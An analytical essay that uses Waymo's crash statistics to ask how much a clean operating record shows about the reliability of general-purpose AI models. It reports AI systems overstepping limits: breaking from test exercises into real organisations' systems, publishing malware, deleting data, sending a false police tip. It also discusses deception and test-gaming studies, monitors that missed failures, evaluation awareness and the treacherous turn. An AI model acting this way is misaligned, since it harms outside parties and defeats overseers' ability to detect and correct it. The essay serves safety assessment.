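Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares them with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

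Waymo makes two important adjustments when it compares its cars with human drivers. It raises the human injury crash rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, both for its own cars and for human drivers. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the rate of one in 200 would here make them look twice as bad as they are. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

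| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes, and number expected at the human rate | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

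The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate, so they are somewhat too narrow. Even so, there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers on these streets, and fewer serious-injury crashes as well.

Waymo's cars have had no serious-injury crashes in three of the five cities, and its chart shows the same 100% reduction for each. But some of these records are much stronger evidence than others that the cars are safer than human drivers. Cars that crashed at the human rate would be expected to have about ten such crashes in Los Angeles, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 23,000. In Austin they would be expected to have 3.6, with a 3% chance of none, and in Atlanta only 1.9, with a 15% chance of none.

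The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, checked Waymo's performance independently. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers removed duplicates from the crash reports that companies filed with the government from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

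Waymo's rate of all police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than the human rate. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The advantage over human drivers is therefore less certain for minor crashes than for crashes that cause injuries.

### Deaths

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it does not report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles would result in about three deaths on average, and a fleet with exactly that death rate would have a 21% chance of one death or none. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. That crash is little evidence about Waymo's software, but a count of deaths that ignores fault has to include it.

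There is some indirect evidence that deaths are rarer too. If serious crashes are 95% rarer and about the same share of them are fatal, deaths should also be much rarer. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

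Both arguments concern the kinds of crash that human drivers have. They make it likely that Waymo's cars would avoid most of the deaths caused by speeding, drunk driving and distraction, but they are much weaker evidence about new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics most often complain that the average driver is too easy a standard. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the figures might look less impressive beside new cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of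 the gap.

The comparison with the average driver does not show how Waymo compares with a sober and attentive one. Nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The average overstates Waymo's relative safety for someone who already drives carefully, and probably understates it for someone deciding whether to take a taxi instead of a trip with a drunk driver.

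The adjustments to the human rate could also be wrong. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 for Los Angeles. If human drivers in San Francisco had the Los Angeles rate, Waymo would still have 73% fewer injury crashes there. Removing the correction for unreported injuries would lower the overall reduction from 82% to about 74%. Waymo's injury rate may also be lower partly because its cars sometimes travel empty. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

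A more serious limitation is that the record covers a narrow range of driving conditions. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the published comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo doesn't claim that the record covers more than this, but readers who see "95% fewer" may miss these limits.

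Crash counts also miss harm that involves no crash. In July 2026 the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If a driverless car delayed an ambulance and the patient died as a result, crash counts would not include the death.

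### Thousands of cars with the same software

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars share their software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the next car to encounter it may well mishandle it too.

This happened on freeways in the spring of 2026. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes five cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles and consisted of a software update.

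Adding up miles across the fleet is still reasonable for most collisions, but the number of lane closures is a better measure of exposure to this fault. A shared fault could also cause several serious crashes in one day. The intervals in the table don't account for this because they are calculated as if crashes were independent.

### A school bus and a software update

Waymo's software changes every few months, and one update shows that an earlier record can be weak evidence about a new version. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. Waymo's cars also had instructions not to block buses and other priority vehicles, and for a long time the two requirements did not conflict.

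NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the new software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. In the case that led NHTSA to investigate, a car stopped, then went around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children who were getting off (NHTSA, 2025).

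Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. Those miles provided no evidence about this behaviour, which according to Waymo first appeared in the August release. The behaviour caused no collisions, so the new release also had a clean record by that measure. Field monitoring and twelve police citations exposed the fault.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

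Waymo said it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Those eight months without a citation are limited evidence of reliability, because schools close for much of the summer and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the violation. To judge this record, an assessor would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many of those encounters somebody checked.

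Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new driving an update needs. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to satisfy their confident assessor. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The August release was in wide use for about two months. At the present rate of 4 million miles a week, the fleet would drive about 35 million miles in that time, which would be enough for an assessor who is 99% sure but not for one who is 80% sure.

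Waymo can much more easily rebuild the evidence about injuries for each release. In 35 million miles, human drivers would have about 130 injury crashes and seven serious ones, so Waymo would soon notice if a release were as dangerous as they are. Human drivers would cause only about 0.4 deaths over the same distance, which is too few for Waymo to rebuild the evidence about deaths for each release.

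Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases. It says that dividing them would weaken the statistics and that researchers routinely group different versions of a safety technology. Its cumulative results have been steady as the fleet grew. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reports the same reduction at 220 million. But a cumulative figure changes slowly. If the injury rate had doubled in the latest quarter, the 82% would have slipped only to about 79%. Results for each release or quarter would be a better test of whether an update had made the cars worse.

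### What companies have to report

Since 2021 a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as amended in April 2025. A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies report less serious crashes monthly.

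Under the amendment, a company usually no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its driverless car and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. This change has little effect on the data about injuries. The cars' sensors record nearly every impact, and a company that hid one would risk its permission to operate, so companies probably report nearly all injury crashes. The share reported is certainly higher than for human drivers.

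Companies also no longer have to file a report for a month in which they had no crashes. If an assessor finds no report for a month, they can't tell whether the company had no crashes or failed to report them.

The order also does not require companies to report mileage. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. IIHS president David Harkey said the current system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the amended order does little about companies that underreport.

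Near misses are the largest gap in the crash reports. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require companies to report them because of the extra work involved. A car that passes a stopped school bus and hits nothing therefore need not appear in the reports. To learn of such incidents, NHTSA relies on complaints, the press and the companies' separate duty to report safety defects. NHTSA calls the crash-reporting order an early-warning mechanism and plans to make it a permanent regulation. The government is also developing rules for how automated vehicles must behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

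### How the cars fail

The recalls give some idea of what goes wrong. In the school-bus cases, the software prioritised clearing the way for a bus over staying stopped for it. In the freeway cases, Waymo found that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo also reported in May 2026 that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. These are mostly failures to choose the right response in an unusual situation rather than failures to see a car ahead.

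Waymo can usually explain such a failure afterwards, but it may not understand the cause well enough to prevent the next one. After the spring incidents, it improved the software's recognition of construction zones and returned to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes, and on 9 November they had another three (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody was hurt. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways nationwide.

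The recall that followed covered all 4,488 vehicles. A second recall, issued the same day, concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Waymo did not yet have a remedy for that fault. Aviation's method of learning from failures depends on each correction removing the cause of the failure. Incidents with school buses and with closed lanes continued after the corrections meant to prevent them, so a new software release should not get credit for fixing a fault until cars running it have met the same situation many times.

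Waymo is currently dealing with the freeway fault by keeping its cars off freeways. This removes the danger even if nobody fully understands the fault, and the cars' record on city streets remains as relevant as before. But if the cars return to freeways with new software, the lane closures they passed safely under the old version will be weak evidence about the new one.

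## General-purpose AI models against the four conditions

Waymo's software only drives cars, on roads Waymo has already mapped. A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, answers questions, writes programs and increasingly works as an agent, taking actions on computers for hours with little supervision. Some people expect these models to become safe the way aircraft did, through use and repair.

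### The turbojet comparison

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, has compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. (An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend.) He argues that people make turbojets, cars and rockets safe through continual refinement, and that AI will improve the same way. He told TIME that airliners needed "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", and that it would have been stupid to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of people had died during aviation's trial and error.

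LeCun is right about the history, but airliners improved because their designs changed slowly, so a lesson from one crash still applied to the next aircraft. His comparison is also out of date. Nobody had built a turbojet in 1920, and LeCun was talking about superhuman systems, which he did not expect language models to become. General-purpose models are now in service, so an assessor can ask the same questions about them as about any other machine.

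OpenAI defends a similar approach, iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of systems and learns from how each behaves in use. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that nobody can foresee every problem from theory, so developers have to test systems in the real world. The company also described the development of AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks as continuous progress rather than a sudden leap. That assumption matters because small failures give warning of large ones only if each system resembles the next.

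Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to where this puts the burden of proof. He argued that the document tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, a clean record becomes a reason to release even when it is too short or too poorly observed to show anything. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the document strong given its assumptions but strongly disagreed with several of them. On the other side, Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes the case for repair in deliberately blunt terms. Two of its theses are that detection matters more than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Repair needs both to be roughly true, because people cannot fix a failure that they never see or do not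 survive.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which staff used internally under monitoring. In one case, they told it to post its results only on the company's chat system, but it got around its restrictions and published them on a public website, as a benchmark's general instructions asked entrants to do. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model, added monitoring of whole tasks instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

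This is evidence for iterative deployment, because limited use exposed faults that the existing tests had missed, while doing little harm. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the public posting, it could not undo all the effects, because other entrants had already seen the posting and built on it. The company also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. It did not state the exposure over that period, so a reader cannot tell how much this failure-free record shows.

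### What to count as exposure

Hardly any of the requests people send to a general-purpose model give it an opportunity to fail in most of the ways they fear. A request for a recipe, for example, is over in seconds and involves no access to anyone's bank account. Counting every request as a test would therefore overstate the evidence of reliability. If people sent a model a billion requests a day, a month without a certain kind of failure would count as 30 billion failure-free demands, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 10 billion, a record no airliner has.

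A set of incidents from 2026 shows how much the unit matters. Developers test a model's hacking ability with exercises in which it must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models, during such exercises, broke into real organisations' systems. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The failure rate depends on which runs go into the denominator:

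| What is counted | Runs with such a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the transcripts that Anthropic eventually searched | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Runs that Anthropic first identified as possibly able to reach the internet | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's runs of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

The rows involve different models, and AISI's incident covers a wider range of harmful actions, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, an assessor who had applied the middle rate to AISI's exercise would have put the chance of any failure in 43 runs at about 1 in 550. The first row is even more misleading, because most of its 481 million transcripts came from tasks with no route to the internet.

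The length of a run also matters, because a model that works for a day makes far more decisions than one that answers a question, and has more chances to meet a restriction and look for a way past it. Each of the seven failed runs in Anthropic's assessment lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. For failures of this kind, hours of autonomous work or encounters with a restriction would be better units than conversations, just as landings are a better unit than flight hours in aviation.

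A record of ordinary use can put a useful upper limit on the rate of some failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent has completed 10 million sessions with no report that it deleted a user's files without permission, and that one user in ten would report such a deletion. The record is equivalent to a million fully observed sessions, which puts the upper limit at 1 in 333,000 sessions. If the sessions come in groups of 100 from the same customer, with a correlation of 0.05 within each group, the limit rises to about 1 in 56,000. Another few months of use would lower it.

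The same 10 million coding sessions provide almost no evidence about what a model would do with several days' control of a power company's network. If 200 such deployments had gone well, the rule of three would show only that fewer than 1.5% go badly, and nobody would accept a failure rate that high for a power grid. The coding sessions help only to the extent that an assessor already believes good behaviour carries over from one setting to the other. Some opportunities have never arisen, such as a model's first real chance to stop its operators from shutting it down. The exposure in those cases is zero, so the record puts no upper bound on the failure rate.

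### One fault in every copy

A developer runs many copies of a model at once, all with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A fault in one copy is therefore present in all. The copies don't behave identically, because each receives different text and a model's output is partly random, but they can fail together. One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 that all attacked the same real company.

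Later simulations allow a rough estimate of how strongly such failures cluster. In a reconstruction of the exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If we use these shares as the correlation between runs of the same scenario, a thousand runs provide about as much information as 1.25 independent scenarios at 80%, or 3.3 at 30%. A million runs would provide barely more. The 80% and 30% figures are probably too high for ordinary work, because the scenario was chosen to provoke the failure.

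Different products may also share faults. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that the company trained these two cheaper models with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra. Models from rival companies may have faults in common too. In AISI's investigation of its own incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) found the problems most pronounced in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in other providers' models. A customer who switches suppliers therefore may not avoid the fault.

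### Two months in service

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic was testing Mythos 5.1 by 9 September and released Fable 5.2, which uses the same model as Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. In the autumn of 2026, a leading model lasted about two months before its developer released a better one.

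That is too short for a version to build much of a record of its own. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no prior opinion who has seen two months without a failure can be 95% sure of only about three more failure-free days at the same level of use.

An assessor could apply an earlier version's record to a new one if each version were reliably no worse than the last. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that even a small version change can make a model worse. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI's tests caught the decline before release, which counts in the tests' favour.

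New abilities can make an old record irrelevant even when nothing gets worse. Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying. The earlier models had a good record of staying within their limits partly because they stopped so readily. Similarly, the Therac-20 had a good safety record partly because its interlocks hid a software error.

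The way people use AI models also changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes a shift towards agents that carry out long tasks with growing autonomy. Even if a model had stayed the same, a record from last year's conversations would reflect a different mix of demands from the one it faces now.

Findings about models go out of date just as fast. Four days after an independent researcher published evidence that models often keep cheating on tests even when they are obviously being tested, a new release behaved differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to use a forbidden shortcut and added one line saying that it measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work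 very tentative, and it covers only one task.

Developers use earlier models as evidence when they assess new ones. Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), includes usage patterns and experience with prior models in its background evidence. Regulators reason the same way about a new airliner, and this evidence deserves some weight. But aviation authorities count only earlier versions that are clearly similar to the new one, and AI developers have no agreed measure of how similar two models are.

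### What the companies found, and when

The public record of AI models includes failures. In the worst of the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In a third, an internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. The fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

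In a comparable case at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol escaped an internal test and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to 钛媒体's Chinese report *当AI学会“看人下菜碟* (2026). The model carried out more than 17,000 operations without anyone noticing at the time.

Delays in finding such failures show that reporting was incomplete. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 runs. The review left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and in August staff found a fourth incident among them. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed in the company's own files for about seven months.

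Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is a rough check on *d*, the share of failures that observers catch, because a search that catches half of such incidents would find all four only 6% of the time. The check is weaker than a test with planted faults, since the people who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like.

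Further disclosures followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four kinds, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Nobody detected and reported the error for two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026.

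Anthropic considers these cases minimal in impact and much less severe than the earlier break-ins. They are still useful precursors, because they show models working around restrictions before the consequences became serious. Publishing them is also a good sign, just as a rise in aviation reports can be. But the company decides what meets its criteria for publication. All of these cases also came from its own tests and internal use or from AISI's tests, where investigators had complete transcripts. In ordinary use, a company may see a conversation without learning what the user did next. If a model's wrong advice leads to an illness or a lost investment, the harm may look like any other illness or loss, just as the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib looked like other heart attacks.

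Automatic monitoring can raise *d*, though its errors may coincide with the model's. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents. Other monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. The same bad reasoning accompanied the model's failure and hid it from the monitors, so it was a common cause of two failures that an assessor might have treated as independent.

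UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues found that some are weakening faster than they had expected. If *d* falls from one version to the next, the number of recorded failures can fall too, even if the models have not improved.

### What the law requires companies to report

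The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it is unclear how far that exemption covers a test that spills onto the real internet.

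California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
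- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last of these is the closest to a near-miss report, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

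Most of the events of 2026 seem to fall below these thresholds. Neither the false police tip nor the break-ins injured anyone, so SB 53 probably did not require a report of either. Under the EU Act, the duty to report the break-ins would depend on whether stolen data and deleted records count as serious harm, and on the exemption for testing. Neither law sets up routine reporting of near misses or makes companies publish how many long autonomous tasks their models perform. Without that number, even a full list of incidents would not yield a failure rate. Driverless-car crash reports in the United States have the same gap.

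### What engineers can predict

Anthropic traced its incidents to two patterns of behaviour, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In the first, a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. In the second, it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Both had appeared in milder form in earlier models, but Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause for the biased reasoning, and its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models in an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the operational cause as a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment, which explains how the models reached the internet but not why they behaved as they did there.

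Some repairs rest on a partial explanation. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember the instructions made them follow them for longer. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from training. Such repairs resemble aviation's method of finding a cause and correcting it, but nobody yet knows what other faults the same training leaves in place.

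Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. They can identify internal patterns that correspond to particular ideas, and can sometimes change the model's behaviour by altering those patterns. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using interpretability along with other methods such as searching the training data.

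Finding a goal that someone has planted is easier than forecasting behaviour in a situation nobody has tried. Even after the fact, Anthropic's interpretability work on the 2026 incidents only "weakly suggested" that a model's statements might differ from its internal state. Researchers do not yet have an equivalent of Paris' law for metal fatigue that would let them calculate from a language model's weights how often it will fail at a new kind of task.

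Windows on Theory argues that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. Aviation partly supports the claim that it isn't necessary, because regulators can rely on the records of similar aircraft. A developer that replaces its model every two months has much less of a comparable record, so it needs a theory more.

### Behaviour that depends on being watched

A deeper problem is that even a large, well-kept record would be poor evidence of reliability if the model behaved well in every situation the record contains but badly in the situations that matter most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined decades in which smarter AI systems cause fewer accidents, until people conclude from the record that more intelligence means more safety. An AI with goals that people would reject has a reason to cooperate while it is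 weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It would stop cooperating only once it was strong enough to succeed, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

A sound model and one that misbehaves only when the stakes are high would both produce a clean record at low stakes, so the likelihood ratio between them is one. More low-stakes operation rules out models that are generally unreliable, but it cannot distinguish between these two.

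The argument holds even if the AI is not hostile. 钛媒体 describes a simpler case studied by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. One kind of model does what its developers want, while another does whatever the automatic grader in its training will reward. In normal training the grader rewards what the developers want, so the two kinds behave identically and no amount of ordinary training data would reveal the difference. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other learned the opposite. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, in a task that could not be finished without editing it. A late version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader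 rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

A model's good behaviour can depend on being watched only if the model can tell when somebody may be watching. Models now often consider whether they are being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), drawing on AISI's findings, reports that in 96% of episodes in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility. If a tester ran 1,000 such episodes and saw no failure, the result, taken at face value, would put the failure rate below 0.3%. An assessor who trusted only the 40 episodes in which the model did not consider whether it was being evaluated could only put the rate below about 7%.

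That is the most suspicious reading, because considering a possibility is not the same as acting on it. The effect on behaviour is harder to measure. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, interpretability tools and an AI judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses this figure and complains that the company gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

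There is good evidence that awareness of a test doesn't necessarily make a model look better than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved the results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. The study covers ordinary production work, where the stakes are mostly low, so it cannot settle Bostrom's question. Its findings also seem hard to reconcile with peralice's result for Fable 5.2, which may mean that models differ or that the line added in that experiment revealed what the test was for.

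The same uncertainty affects the apparent improvement in newer models. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. In an earlier study, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI wrote that it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and recognising tests could look harmless until deployment.

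### Would such a model slip?

One reply to Bostrom is that hiding bad intentions perfectly is difficult. A model would have to recognise every test, judge the stakes correctly each time and never make a mistake across millions of conversations. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the alternative to the treacherous turn a "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values reveals them before it can hide them.

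How much this helps depends on how often a disguised model would slip and whether anyone would notice. Suppose an assessor begins with a 10% suspicion that a model is disguised in this way, and then sees no slip. The occasions in the table are only those on which a slip was possible:

| How often a disguised model slips | Share of slips noticed | Suspicion after 1,000 occasions | After 10,000 occasions |
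|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None to notice | 10% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | All | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in ten | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 3.9% | Under 0.001% |

With these invented numbers, a clean record is strong evidence against poorly hidden faults but almost no evidence against very well hidden ones. Better models may move from the bottom row towards the top, because the abilities that make them useful also help them recognise a test.

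The failures observed so far are somewhat reassuring about motive. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. A model hiding its intentions until a better opportunity would be unlikely to publish malicious software during a routine test. These incidents are therefore better evidence of carelessness than of a hidden plan, though a reckless model can also do great damage.

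Bad behaviour in a test is also more informative than good behaviour. A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not excuse misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

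Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. As the article's title indicates, cheating at low stakes is a reason to expect trouble at high stakes. Given Bostrom's argument, though, we can't infer honesty at high stakes from honesty at low stakes. The decline in cheating is still welcome because it removes a known fault, even if others remain.

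### Verdict on each condition

If a model behaves differently when it is being watched, the problem is partly one of exposure. If a failure occurs only when the model judges the stakes to be high and the chance of correction low, no other occasion adds to *n*. Good reporting cannot make up for this, because the other occasions would produce no failure to report. Only knowledge of how models fail could justify counting them, and that knowledge is still poor.

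| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enough independent exposure | Partly met | Ordinary use gives ample opportunity for common, visible failures, but long autonomous tasks with access to critical systems are few and their failures may be shared across copies |
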